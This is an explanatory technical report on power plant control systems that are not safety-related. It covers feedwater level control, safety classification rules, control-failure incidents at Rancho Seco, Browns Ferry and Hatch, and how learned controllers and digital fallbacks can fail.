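# AI in Power Plant Control Systems That Are Not Safety-Related: Assessing Failure Modes and Fallback

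## Control systems, safety systems and learned controllers

Non-safety-related control systems automatically run a power plant in normal operation, holding water levels, pressures, temperatures and electrical output near their intended values. They are not relied on to protect people in an accident. Separate safety systems do that by shutting the plant down, cooling it and, in a nuclear plant, containing radioactivity.

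Engineers traditionally write the rules that a control system follows. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or on a simulation. A plant owner who installs one needs to know how it can fail and what will take over when it does. The rules about which systems count as safety systems are most explicit for nuclear plants, but most of the experience with learned control comes from coal, gas and process plants.

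### Feedback and the PID controller

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the reactor passes through the tubes of several steam generators and boils a second supply of water outside the tubes. The steam drives the turbine, condenses, and returns as feedwater. Feedwater control keeps the right amount of water in each steam generator. Too little water uncovers the tubes, which can overheat, and too much lets moisture and impurities travel with the steam towards the turbine. Thomas, Whaley and Federico report in *Operational Challenges to Feedwater/Steam Generator Water Level Control* that feedwater control and turbine control have historically been the top contributors to unplanned nuclear outages.

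The basic tool is a feedback loop. A sensor measures the level, and the controller subtracts that measurement from the setpoint, or target level, to get the error. The controller uses the error to compute a command to the feedwater valve. The valve changes the flow, which changes the level, and the sensor measures again.

Most industrial loops compute the command with a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

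u(t) = KP · e(t) + KI · ∫ e(t) dt + KD · de(t)/dt

Here u is the correction to the valve position, e is the error, and the three K values are gains that an engineer chooses. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps adjusting the valve until the error is gone, even if the valve sticks a little or a flow reading is slightly off. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the approach to the setpoint.

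Suppose the setpoint is 44%, the level has been at 41% for a minute, and it has just begun to rise by 0.1 points a second. With KP = 2, KI = 0.02 per second and KD = 5 seconds, the proportional term opens the valve by 6 points, the integral term opens it by another 3.6, and the derivative term closes it by 0.5. An engineer can check that sum by hand and predict how the controller will respond to any other error.

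### Three-element feedwater control

Steam generator water level is hard to control because it initially moves the wrong way when steam demand changes. When the turbine draws more steam, pressure in the steam generator drops, the bubbles in the water expand, and the measured level rises even though the vessel is losing water. Engineers call this effect swell. They call the opposite effect, which follows a fall in steam demand, shrink. Control Global's *Taming the Shrink-Swell Dragon* explains that a controller acting on level alone would cut feedwater when the steam generator needed more.

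The usual remedy is three-element control, which adds steam flow and feedwater flow to the level measurement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, teaches one version in the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* (1998). The controller forms two errors:

flow error = steam flow − feedwater flow

level error = programmed level − measured level, after a time lag

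When the turbine takes more steam, the flow error immediately turns positive and opens the valve. Swell drives the level error the other way, but the lag delays that signal, so the flow error acts first. Once the swell has passed, the level error brings the water back to its programmed level. The controller is proportional-plus-integral, a PID controller without the derivative term, and it is tuned so that the level error eventually outweighs the flow error. The scheme is used from 15 to 100 percent power. A second, slower loop varies the speed of the feed pumps to keep the valve about half open, where it controls flow best.

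The setpoint also changes with power. In the Westinghouse design it rises from 33% at no load to 44% at 20% power and stays there. The low starting value reflects accident analysis, because it limits the severity of a steam pipe break. The higher value leaves room for shrink when load drops, and the cap at 44% keeps the steam dry.

### Control and protection

The same level instruments also trigger automatic shutdowns. Each steam generator has three level channels, and if two of them read 21%, the reactor trips, meaning that it shuts down rapidly and automatically. If two read 78%, the turbine trips and the feedwater shuts off. The percentages are of an instrument range that covers only the top 8 feet of the water column. If the controller lets the level drift from the normal 44%, it can therefore fall only a little under two feet before the reactor trips, or rise less than three feet before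 the turbine trips.

Those trips are the work of a protection system, which compares a measurement with a fixed limit and acts only when the limit is passed, taking one action that its designers chose in advance. A fault in it can go unnoticed for months, until a test or a real demand exposes it. A control system works all the time, so a failure at any moment affects the plant directly. The NRC's *Item A-47*, a review of control-system failures, describes protection systems as tripping the reactor and starting emergency cooling, and control systems as keeping the plant within prescribed limits, with no safety function to perform in an accident. The NRC conducted the review because control failures can still disturb the plant enough to affect its safety systems.

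If the plant calls on a protection system λ times a year, and the system fails on a fraction p of those calls, unprotected events happen about λ × p times a year. In *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says it normally expects a safety case (the documented argument that a plant is safe) to assume no better than one failure in ten years for control instrumentation. If control failures that need protection happen at that rate, and p is one in a thousand (an illustrative value), they lead to an unprotected event about once in 10,000 years. If the controller instead fails this way every year, an unprotected event happens about once in 1,000 years, even though the protection system is unchanged.

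ONR therefore wants control systems to handle normal disturbances without triggering safety systems, and control faults never to demand more of a safety system than it can handle. The multiplication is valid only if the control failure leaves the protection intact, so ONR expects data to pass from the more important system to the less important one, with one-way devices blocking the return path.

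### Why "switch it off" is seldom an answer

A protection system can have a safe action because someone chose it ahead of time: drop the control rods, close the turbine valves. Feedwater control has no equivalent. The mass of water M in a steam generator follows the balance

dM/dt = feedwater flow − steam flow

and any lasting mismatch, however small, ends at one trip or the other. Closing the valve boils the steam generator down towards 21%. Opening it fully drives the level towards 78%. Freezing it in place works for as long as steam demand stays put, and nobody can promise how long that will be.

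Designers specify a feedwater flow even after a turbine trip, when the plant needs far less water. In one feedwater control diagram from the NRC, a turbine trip sends the main valve signal to 0% and the bypass valve signal to 33%.

A few control functions can be left off. The steam dump valves, which send surplus steam to the condenser when the turbine suddenly takes less, close by spring force if they lose their air supply. The NRC classes them as "control grade" in the Westinghouse design, and they are not needed for a safe shutdown. They can stay closed because relief and safety valves can vent the surplus steam to the atmosphere instead. Tripping the whole plant is also possible as a last resort, but a trip is itself a large transient and stops the plant's output. For most control functions, disconnecting the controller is therefore of little use until someone has decided what will replace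 it.

### What "safety-related" means

American rules ask what the plant relies on in an accident. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.2 Definitions* covers equipment that must keep working during and after "design basis events", the disturbances and accidents that the design has to withstand, in order to assure any one of the following:

- the integrity of the boundary that holds the reactor coolant under pressure
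- the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down
- the ability to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation near the regulatory guideline doses

The reactor trip on low level meets this test. Ordinary level control does not, which makes it non-safety-related.

The boundary is not fully settled, because § 50.2 does not define a design basis event. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a definition that would be based on how often the initiating event occurs. Existing plants could keep the current approach. The NRC's slides for a public meeting, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), gave December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule.

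Dividing systems into safety-related and non-safety-related also hides much variation within the second group. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.69 Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* sets out an optional American scheme that divides each group again by how much a system's function matters to risk, so a system can be non-safety-related and still safety-significant. Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that the NRC affirmed in March 2026, builds the same idea into its basic categories, which are set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.460 Safety categorization and special treatments*. For a learned controller, risk significance is more informative than the two-way split, because two controllers can both be non-safety-related while one is far more capable of starting an accident sequence.

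Elsewhere, grading starts with the function. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the broader term "important to safety", which covers any instrumentation and control system whose failure could expose workers or the public to radiation. The IAEA's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* lists reactor control systems as an example. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61226, *Nuclear power plants* (2020), first sorts functions into categories by their importance to safety. It then classifies the systems that perform them, and the class determines the design criteria, including those for reliability and quality assurance.

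British practice is consistent with that standard. ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025) sorts functions into Categories A, B and C, and equipment into Classes 1, 2 and 3, with A and 1 the most demanding. A function's initial category depends on the radiation dose that would result if it failed and nothing else intervened, and on how often the plant needs it. Plants need control functions continuously, which tends to put them in a high category. Building everyday control equipment to the highest standards is difficult, so ONR allows a designer to lower the category of a preventive function if a protective function takes a higher one to compensate. A control system can therefore be given a lower class because the protection behind it is strong.

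The term "safety-related" means different things in Britain and the United States. In Britain, a "safety-related" system runs the plant and also brings some claimed safety benefit, whereas a "safety system" responds to faults. The same feedwater controller can therefore be safety-related in Britain and non-safety-related in the United States.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where feedwater level control falls |
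|---|---|---|
| US, § 50.2 | Whether the plant relies on the equipment during and after design basis events | Non-safety-related |
| US, § 50.69 (optional) | The same test, plus significance to risk | Non-safety-related, of high or low significance |
| US, Part 53 (optional) | Safety significance, in three categories | One of the two non-safety-related categories, depending on the plant's analysis |
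| IAEA | Role in safety, or potential of a failure to cause exposure | Important to safety, if its failure could cause exposure |
| IEC 61226 and UK | Importance of the function, then the system's part in it | Depends on the safety case; "safety-related" in British usage if it has a claimed safety benefit |

Engineers at coal and gas plants similarly separate basic process control, which regulates fuel, air, water and steam, from protective functions, which cut the fuel when the flame goes out or the boiler runs short of water. The US military's boiler plant manual, *TM 5-810-15*, describes two- and three-element control of the water level in a boiler drum, which uses steam flow to correct for shrink and swell, as nuclear plants do.

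### Learned controllers

Engineers write the control law of a conventional controller and can inspect it, as with the PID formula above. A learned controller is usually a neural network or another fitted function. Training sets its many adjustable numbers, and nobody writes down how it should respond to a particular reading, such as 41% and rising.

Training takes two main forms. In imitation, the developer collects records of plant conditions and the commands that an operator or an existing controller gave, then adjusts the network until its commands closely match the recorded ones. This is supervised learning, in which every training example includes the expected answer. The result depends heavily on the records, which contain relatively few upsets because a well-run plant produces thousands of hours of steady operation for every hour of upset.

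In reinforcement learning the developer supplies a score, the reward, and no answers. The controller tries commands, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens whatever raises the total reward over time. A simple reward for feedwater might be

r = −(level − setpoint)² − c · (change in valve position)²

which penalises both level error and wear on the valve, with c fixing the trade between them. Reinforcement learning can find better strategies than any operator's, but it optimises the reward exactly as written, in the simulated plant. If the simulator models swell badly, so will the controller.

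Some products combine the approaches, or train a model of the plant and leave a conventional optimiser to choose the commands.

Whether a model keeps learning after installation matters as much as how it was trained. A fixed, or pre-trained, model keeps the same internal numbers, while a continuously learning model adjusts them using live data, which helps when equipment fouls and wears. Showing that a continuously learning model is safe requires showing that every change it could make to itself is safe. The consultancy Adelard, writing for the British regulator, considers that infeasible in most cases. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) therefore assumes pre-trained systems unless it states otherwise. A plant can still retrain a fixed model offline and test the new version before installing it.

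A learned controller can occupy several places in a loop, and its place largely determines what happens when someone disconnects it:

- It can advise. The network displays a recommended setpoint or valve position, and an operator decides whether to use it. Disconnecting it leaves the loop untouched.
- It can choose setpoints for a PID controller that still drives the valve. A bad choice does real harm here, since the PID controller will faithfully hold whatever level it receives, including one just above the 21% trip. Disconnecting the network leaves a working loop, and the plant can go back to the engineers' level programme.
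- It can tune the PID controller by adjusting the gains. The formula stays readable, but poor gains can turn a steady loop into an oscillating one. The engineers' original gains are the natural thing to return to.
- It can command equipment, sending its output straight to the valve or adding a correction to the PID controller's output. If it drives the valve alone, disconnecting it leaves the valve with no controller at all, and something else has to be ready to take over at once.

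## How a control failure can trip a plant or strain its safety systems

A controller that drives the feedwater valve can start a sequence that ends with safety systems running. If it closes the valve too far, the water level falls, an alarm sounds, and the operators have to correct the level before it reaches 21%, when the reactor trips. After a trip, the fuel keeps giving off decay heat, which has to be removed. If main feedwater has failed, the auxiliary feedwater pumps have to take over.

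The value of the alarm depends on how fast the level falls. Suppose the alarm sounds at 34%, ten points below the normal 44%. If the level drops by 0.1 points a second, the alarm comes after 100 seconds and the operators have another 130 seconds before the trip. If it drops by a full point a second, the alarm comes after 10 seconds and leaves them 13 seconds. An operator can correct the slow failure by hand, but is unlikely to diagnose the fast one in time.

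Conventional controllers also fail this way. *Feedwater Controller Failure Causes Reactor Scram on Low Water Level* (1988) is an event report from the operator of Hatch 1, a boiling water reactor in Georgia. A scram is a reactor trip.

### Control failures as initiating events

Accident analysts call the first disturbance in a sequence an initiating event. It can be a pipe break, a loss of grid power or a control failure. For a control failure, analysts assume that the control system has already done the wrong thing, then ask whether the safety systems can bring the plant to a safe state without it.

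Even with good safety systems, more frequent control failures lead to more unprotected events. The NRC faced this problem in the early 1980s with "anticipated transients without scram", in which a fairly routine disturbance coincides with a failure of the reactor protection system. A staff study had suggested that severe cases might be unacceptably frequent, and the NRC put the historical rate of anticipated transients at about ten a year. Cutting the number of transients tenfold reduces this risk as much as making the protection system ten times more reliable.

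Demands on safety systems also expose faults that nobody knew about. In one event the NRC analysed, operators at a boiling water reactor were preparing a pump for service when an air bubble got into the feed system and tripped the feedwater pumps. The reactor scrammed and two emergency pumps received start signals. One of them started but would not come up to speed because a limit switch on a valve had failed. Operators might otherwise have found that fault in a routine test, when the plant did not need the pump.

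Even a trip in which everything works puts some strain on the plant, because thick metal parts heat and cool quickly, and designers allow for only a limited number of such cycles.

### Rancho Seco, 1985

Rancho Seco was a 916-megawatt pressurised water reactor near Sacramento, California. A single integrated control system (ICS) ran its feedwater, steam valves and control rods, and a failure of the ICS could disturb all three at once. Many other plants divide this work among electrically independent controllers, so when one fails, the others tend to steady the plant.

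The plant had an early warning in March 1978, when a dropped light bulb cut the power to a group of instruments. The ICS was still working, but it acted on false readings and closed the feedwater control valves. The reactor then overcooled severely. NRC reviewers later concluded that a slightly different course of events could have damaged the core, even without any further equipment failure.

On 26 December 1985 the ICS lost power. The NRC's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco* traces the cause to a power supply monitor. The ICS had redundant 24-volt power supplies, fed from two separate sources, but a single monitor switched them all off if the voltage fell to 22 volts or less for half a second. The designers chose this because nobody could predict how the ICS would behave on low voltage, whereas they thought they understood how it would behave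 with none. At 4:14 a.m., with the reactor at 76% power, the monitor failed and opened the two switches that fed the supplies. The redundancy did not help because every supply depended on that monitor.

The fallback was a fixed valve position. The ICS sent each valve a signal between −10 volts (closed) and +10 volts (open), so when the system went dead and the signal fell to zero, the valve moved to half open. The designers had expected a half-open valve to disturb the plant less than a fully open or fully closed one.

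With the power gone, the valves that release surplus steam went to half open, as did the auxiliary feedwater valves. The main feedwater pumps slowed to minimum speed, too slow to push water into the steam generators. The control rods stayed where they were, although a working ICS would have inserted them to reduce reactor power. The reactor coolant heated up and its pressure rose until the protection system tripped the reactor, 16 seconds after the loss of power.

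The same valve positions then caused the opposite problem, overcooling. A tripped reactor produces only decay heat, and this one produced little because it had restarted only two days earlier after an outage. The half-open valves kept releasing steam, while auxiliary feedwater flowed into each of the two steam generators at more than 1,000 gallons a minute. Less than three minutes after the trip, falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps. The coolant temperature fell by 100°F (56°C) in seven minutes and by 180°F (100°C) in 26.

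Emergency injection then raised the pressure again while the reactor vessel was still cold. Cold steel is more brittle, and high pressure on a rapidly cooled vessel can make an existing flaw grow, a hazard called pressurised thermal shock. The plant entered the range of pressure and temperature that its designer, Babcock & Wilcox, had defined for this hazard.

The operators could no longer control the affected valves from the control room, so they sent people to close eight valves by hand in four parts of the plant. One auxiliary feedwater valve broke and stayed open, and the isolation valve behind it was stuck. Water filled the steam generator fed by the broken valve and spilled into the steam lines.

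The operators also had poor information. The alarm for the loss of power was also used for a failed cabinet fan, and the plant classed it as needing no immediate action. A flow recorder that relied on ICS power showed about 3 million pounds of feedwater an hour when none was flowing. The operators overlooked a remote shutdown panel from which they could have closed the steam valves sooner. Three of them inspected the power supplies without noticing that the two clearly marked switches were off.

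Someone reclosed the switches after 26 minutes. The operators saw that several valve commands had returned at 100%, quickly reduced them, and stopped the cooldown. The NRC concluded that the utility and the NRC's own staff had largely known of the design weaknesses, and that without changes to the plant the incident "should have been expected".

A fallback position that seems moderate at full power can be badly wrong a minute later, after the reactor has tripped. At Rancho Seco, the operators' remote controls, which were the next fallback, also failed because they depended on the same power as the automatic system.

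### Unresolved Safety Issue A-47

By then the NRC was already examining control failures across the industry. It had identified the subject in 1978, and in 1981 made it Unresolved Safety Issue A-47. The NRC review looked for failures, alone or in selected combinations, that could cause any of five kinds of event:

- overpressure in the reactor system
- overcooling, as at Rancho Seco
- overheating, when the coolant removes too little heat
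- overfilling of a steam generator or reactor vessel
- reactivity events, in which the chain reaction changes unexpectedly

*Evaluation of safety implications of control systems in LWR nuclear power plants* (NUREG-1217), the final technical report published by the NRC in June 1989, examines four plants in depth: a General Electric boiling water reactor and pressurised water reactors from Westinghouse, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. It then considers how far the results apply to other plants of each type. In one supporting study, the NRC contractor EG&G Idaho postulated control failures at the H. B. Robinson plant and worked out whether they would overfill a steam generator or overcool the reactor.

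The review found that most plants already had substantial protection against control failures. The remaining concern was mainly water levels. Szukiewicz, of the NRC's research office, set out the regulatory case for upgrading certain plants to prevent overfilling and to keep steam generators from boiling dry.

The NRC sent its conclusions to reactor owners in September 1989 as Generic Letter 89-19. It recommended that plants without enough existing protection have systems that prevent overfilling and dryout, and check periodically that those systems work. It also recommended that these plants change some emergency procedures so that operators could shut the plant down safely after a small leak of reactor coolant.

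Overfill protection like the 78% trip in the Westinghouse design stops the feedwater when the level gets too high, whatever the cause. It works equally well against a stuck valve, a mistuned PID controller and a neural network that has learned the wrong response, as long as the failure leaves the trip itself intact.

The same cannot be assumed of the rest of the A-47 findings. The reviewers studied selected combinations of failures in the control systems of the 1980s. A learned controller that commands several valves and pumps could operate them together in a combination that nobody has analysed. An owner who gives one controller that much authority has to check again whether the plant's existing analysis covers what the controller can do.

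### Browns Ferry 3, 2006

Digital controls brought new ways for equipment to fail together. Browns Ferry 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, drives water through its core with two recirculation pumps, each with an electronic drive that sets its motor's speed. On 19 August 2006 the plant lost both pumps at once, and staff found that both drives' controllers had stopped responding. A controller in the water purification system had failed at the same moment, even though it had a redundant partner.

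All these controllers were on one Ethernet network. The NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) explains that every device on a basic network has to read each broadcast message, including those meant for other devices. If messages arrive too fast, a device can respond late or lock up. The plant's staff tested the drive controllers and found that they failed at traffic levels the existing network could reach.

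Investigators never determined where the traffic came from. The purification controller might have failed first and flooded the network, or something else might have flooded it and disabled all the controllers together. The purification controller's manufacturer thought the second explanation was more likely. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) ruled out an outside attack because the control network had no connection to networks outside the plant.

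No other controller took over the pumps. Losing them left the reactor with high power and low flow, a condition in which a boiling water reactor can become unstable. The plant's procedure for this case was to scram the reactor by hand. The operators did so, and all the control rods went in.

The NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2006* (2006) gives the power before the event as 100%, whereas the letter to Congress says the operators shut the reactor down from 40%. Both figures are probably right, because a boiling water reactor's power drops when the flow through its core does. The water level then fell far enough that several systems isolated automatically and emergency ventilation started, but the ordinary feedwater system brought the level back to normal. The safety systems worked as designed, and the neighbouring Unit 2 stayed at full power.

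The event was much milder than Rancho Seco. The operators had one clear instruction and the means to carry it out, and the feedwater controls were still working. The operators later restored the drive controllers by switching the control power off and on.

Before restarting, the plant disconnected the drive controllers from the network on Units 2 and 3. Its corrective actions also included firewalls to limit the traffic reaching vulnerable devices. A learned controller that collects data from across a plant is likely to need such a network. The plant therefore has to know what the controller does when the data stop and how the controller's own traffic affects other devices on the network.

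### Hatch 2, 2008

The trouble at Hatch 2, a sister unit of Hatch 1, began when an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the plant's business network, Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post*. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems. The update was designed to synchronise the data on the two, which meant that a computer used only for monitoring could now affect the control system.

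On 7 March 2008, with the reactor at full power, the plant lost its feedwater. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), written before anyone had established the cause, records how each layer of protection responded as the water level in the reactor vessel fell:

| Water level, relative to instrument zero | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 inches above | The reactor scrammed automatically |
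| 35 inches below | Two emergency injection systems started |
| About 60 inches below | The level reached its lowest point and recovered |
| About 150 inches below | Top of the fuel, which the water never approached |

Nothing replaced the lost feedwater until the emergency systems came on. The plant therefore relied on its safety systems to make up for a control failure, and they did so with about 90 inches of water still above the fuel.

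One of them, the high-pressure injection system, did not work smoothly. Its flow began to oscillate, and the operators steadied it by switching to manual control. According to an NRC press release, the unit's performance indicator for high-pressure injection had dropped from "green" to "white", the first step down on a four-colour scale, in the second quarter of 2007. Inspectors had come to review the plant's response to the drop in early March 2008, around the time of the scram. The notification does not connect the earlier problem with the oscillation. Still, a software update on an office computer had led to a real demand on a safety system that was already under extra scrutiny.

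In shadow operation, a plant runs a new controller on live data but does not carry out its commands. This relies on a connection much like the one at Hatch, and the trial is harmless only if that connection cannot carry anything back to the control system.

### Separating control from protection

The U.S. NRC explained to Congress that, under section 50.55a(h) of its regulations, neither credible failures in other systems nor the actions that follow from those failures may prevent a safety system from doing its job. The inclusion of resulting actions matters for control systems because a faulty controller can move equipment as well as stop working.

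Separate power supplies, cabinets and cables address many of the ways one system could disable the other. Shared sensors are a harder problem. Suppose one of a steam generator's three level channels sticks at a high reading, and the feedwater controller uses that channel. The controller cuts the flow and the real level falls. The low-level trip needs low readings from two of the three channels. The stuck channel can't provide one, so the trip now depends on both of the others working.

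If each channel has a 1% chance of being out of order, the trip normally has about a 0.03% chance of failing (3 × 0.01²). With one channel stuck high, that chance rises nearly 70-fold, to about 2% (2 × 0.01), so the fault that makes the trip necessary also makes it less reliable. A one-way data link from protection to control does not help, because the controller affects the protection system through the water level rather than the link.

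Designers can give the controller its own sensor or add a fourth protection channel. They can also feed the controller the middle value of three readings, so that one false reading cannot cause a control error. A learned controller with dozens of input signals needs the same check for each signal it shares with the protection system, including those that only slightly affect its commands.

Sensors can also share pipework. Level instruments measure pressure through thin tubes called sensing lines, and a disturbance in one line can reach several instruments. The NRC's *Browns Ferry 3* records an automatic scram in 2000 that began when workers returned a non-safety-related level instrument to service and disturbed the lines of the reactor's instruments. The procedure was not detailed enough to prevent this.

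A control system can upset protection sensors even when it shares no equipment with them. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 6, 2006* (2006) describes an example from the evening after the 2006 shutdown at Browns Ferry 3. Operators put the steam pressure controller back into service after a repair, but its setpoint was below the actual pressure, so it opened the turbine bypass valves. When the operators noticed and raised the setpoint, the valves closed abruptly. The loss of steam flow through them sent a pressure disturbance through the reactor, which made the level readings swing until they reached the low-level limit. The protection system then closed the main steam isolation valves, although the true water level had not changed.

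In both Browns Ferry cases the error was on the safe side, since protection acted when it did not need to. The 2006 case also shows that reconnecting a controller can be as disruptive as losing it, even when the controller follows its setpoint correctly.

### The maintenance rule

A feedwater controller that is not safety-related can still come under NRC oversight. As the NRC told Congress after Browns Ferry, the maintenance rule (section 50.65 of its regulations) requires plant owners to monitor the effectiveness of their maintenance and correct problems. The rule covers safety-related equipment and some other equipment, including anything whose failure could cause a reactor scram or activate a safety-related system.

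All three incidents began in equipment of that kind. The rule would also cover a learned controller that directly commands feedwater, whatever its safety classification. The owner would have to monitor the controller's performance in service and act if it caused trips. But because the rule relies on past performance, it is better suited to identifying controllers that fail repeatedly than to predicting a new controller's first failure.

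### The cost of a trip

Most trips do no harm to the public, but the owner loses the plant's output. Hatch 2 was shut down for 48 hours, and Industrial Information Resources' *Edwin Hatch Nuclear Unit Offline for Repairs* (2007) gives its capacity as 900 megawatts. The lost output is

900 MW × 48 h = 43,200 MWh

At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that is about $2.2 million of electricity. The owner saves a little fuel but may have to buy replacement power at a higher price.

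Tofino Security's *Case Profile* puts the lost revenue from the two-day outage at Browns Ferry 3 at only $600,000. Tofino sells network protection, so it has no obvious reason to understate the loss. But $600,000 divided by the output lost at Hatch is about $14 per megawatt-hour, which suggests a low electricity price or a narrow definition of the loss. Neither figure includes repair or investigation costs, which can be far larger after a serious event. Months after the Rancho Seco accident, the Los Angeles Times' *Operators Not Ready* said the accident had crippled the utility.

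An owner can set these losses against what a learned controller might earn. Suppose that better control raises the annual output of a 900-megawatt plant by 0.1%, an illustrative figure. If the plant runs all year, the gain is

900 MW × 8,760 h × 0.001 ≈ 7,900 MWh a year

One 48-hour outage cancels about five and a half years of that gain, so the owner loses money if the new controller causes one extra trip in five years.

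## Watchdogs and fallbacks in a conventional digital feedwater controller

To judge whether a learned controller would cause extra trips, an owner first needs to know how often the existing controller fails and what happens when it does. The NRC's *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (2009) describes a detailed study of these questions by Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre. At the time, plants were replacing analogue controls with digital ones, and the NRC had no accepted method of estimating how reliable the new systems were.

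Brookhaven based its model mainly on the system at one operating pressurised water reactor, but lacked some of the design information and filled the gaps with assumptions. The model therefore does not exactly match any real plant.

### Two computers and four controllers

The plant has two steam generators, each with its own feedwater control system. Brookhaven analysed one of these systems at full power. Pairs of sensors measure the water level, steam flow and feedwater flow, and send their readings to a main computer and an identical backup that runs the same software. Ten times a second, the main computer uses three-element control to calculate commands for the main feedwater valve and the feedwater pump.

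Each command passes through a smaller controller in the control room, which normally forwards the main computer's command but forwards the backup's if the main computer has failed. Operators can also set the command with push buttons on the controller.

The main valve and the pump each have one such controller. A third controls a small bypass valve that stays closed at full power. A fourth, the standby controller, normally only displays the pressure difference across the main valve, but it takes control of that valve if the output of the valve's own controller drops to zero.

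The computers are therefore duplicated, but the valve controller and the pump controller are not.

### The watchdog and tracking mode

A crashed computer may be unable to report its own failure, so each computer has an external watchdog timer. While the software runs, it keeps switching one output on and off as a heartbeat, which the watchdog monitors. In Brookhaven's model, if the heartbeat stops for more than half a second, the watchdog signals a failure to the controllers, which switch to the other computer.

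The main computer can also take itself out of service. The valve and pump controllers send their outputs back to it, and its software compares them with the commands it calculated. If they differ widely, the main computer marks itself as failed and the backup takes over. Some faults in the sensor readings have the same result.

Until then, the backup runs in tracking mode, copying the controllers' current outputs. Suppose the valve command is 62% when the main computer crashes. The backup's output is already 62%, so the valve does not jump at the changeover, and the backup calculates new commands from there. If the backup had been calculating independently, its integral term might have accumulated slightly different errors, giving a different command.

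### Checking the sensor readings

The software first checks that each reading is within the instrument's range. The flow signals, for example, are currents between 4 and 20 milliamps, so the software can tell a broken wire, which carries no current, from a true flow of zero. It also rejects readings that change too fast. If both readings in a pair pass these checks, the software compares them and, if they are close enough, uses their average.

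An invalid reading can come from a faulty sensor or transmitter, or from a faulty component inside the main computer. To tell which, the main and backup computers exchange information about the signals they receive. If both find the reading invalid, the fault is in the sensor or its transmitter. If only the main computer does, the fault is in the main computer and the backup should take over.

| Readings in a pair | Water level | Steam flow or feedwater flow |
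|---|---|---|
| Both valid and close together | Use the average | Use the average |
| One invalid because of a sensor fault | Continue with the other reading | Continue with the other reading |
| One invalid because of a fault in the main computer | Switch to the backup computer | Switch to the backup computer |
| Both valid but far apart because of a sensor fault | Try the backup, which finds the same disagreement; automatic control is lost | Control by level alone |
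| Both invalid because of sensor faults | Try the backup, which has the same bad readings; automatic control is lost | Control by level alone |

A level sensor that fails completely causes less trouble than one that gives a plausible wrong reading. If one sensor reads 44% and the other 54%, both readings may pass as valid, and the software cannot tell which is right.

The system can control by level alone without the flow readings, and the study counts this as successful automatic control. That is reasonable while the plant runs steadily, but the controller would handle shrink and swell less well without the flow signals.

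Slow drift can escape all these checks. If one level sensor reads 4 points too high and the software accepts the difference, the software holds the average of the two readings at the setpoint and the true level settles 2 points too low. Brookhaven assumed that a drifting signal would eventually leave the valid range and be caught. The NRC acknowledges that this assumption is too optimistic for level sensors, because a faulty one can mislead both computers while its readings stay in range.

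### Falling back to manual control

If both computers fail, the valve and pump controllers switch to manual, and each holds its last good command until an operator changes it. Operators have to do this as soon as steam demand changes.

The standby controller covers one failure of the valve controller. If the valve controller's output drops to zero, the standby controller raises its own output to the last valve command. The system adds the two outputs, so the valve can stay near its previous position while an operator takes over. A separate speed controller holds the pump at its last speed if the incoming command is out of range.

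These fallbacks do not cover every failure. The valve controller cannot detect its own internal faults. Its built-in watchdog only flashes the controller's display and does not switch control to anything else.

Brookhaven counted every switch to manual control as a system failure, even if operators could have kept the plant running, so its failure estimates are not estimates of reactor trips.

### Simulating failures in the actual software

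Analysts at Brookhaven began with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they listed the ways each part could fail and worked out the consequences. They did this down to the level of memory chips and the converters that turn sensor signals into numbers. They could trace single failures by hand, but there were far too many combinations of failures to trace that way.

They therefore built a simulation from the computers' actual source code and a translation of the controllers' software. They ran it until it was steady, changed the signals that a failed part would affect, and let it run until the outputs settled. They then used six rules to determine whether automatic control had been lost. Under one rule, for example, it was lost if the valve or pump controller switched to manual.

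The analysts tried 421 single failures, and 112 of them caused a loss of automatic control. They then added a second failure to each of the other 309, and a third wherever the system still kept automatic control.

The order of two failures can determine whether automatic control is lost. Suppose a fault inside the main computer makes one feedwater flow reading go out of range. The backup takes over, and if its signal converter then fails, automatic control is lost. If the backup's converter fails first, the main computer receives a signal that the backup is unavailable. When the flow reading later goes out of range, the main computer stays in control and uses the other reading. The analysts found 510 two-failure sequences in which the order affected the result.

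### Two weaknesses that the plant's hazard analysis missed

Brookhaven found that if the main computer's valve command drops to zero, the standby controller puts the valve in manual before the backup computer can take over, so automatic control is lost even though the backup is working. The standby controller responds to a zero immediately, whereas the main computer's check on the valve controller's output has a one-second delay. The plant's own hazard analysis had considered this failure and concluded that the backup would take over.

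The other weakness arises when a fault in the valve controller's output circuit sends both computers a false signal that the main computer has failed. The main computer goes into tracking mode, and the backup starts calculating commands. But because the valve controller still has the correct status, it continues to take commands from the main computer, which is now only copying the valve controller's output. The old command keeps circulating between them, and the backup's new commands never reach the valve.

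The simulation also produced split changeovers. In one, the valve controller switched to the backup computer while the pump controller kept following the main computer, which was in tracking mode, so the valve responded to changing conditions but the pump command did not.

Both weaknesses occur even when the backup computer is working. A designer who adds another fallback therefore has to check how quickly each fallback acts and whether every device identifies the same computer as being in control.

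### Estimating how often automatic control is lost

Brookhaven used a Markov model to turn the failure sequences into probabilities. A Markov model describes a system as a set of states, with a rate for each move from one state to another. Here, a state is the list of failures so far, in the order they happened. If P is the list of state probabilities and M contains the rates, the model is

dP/dt = M · P

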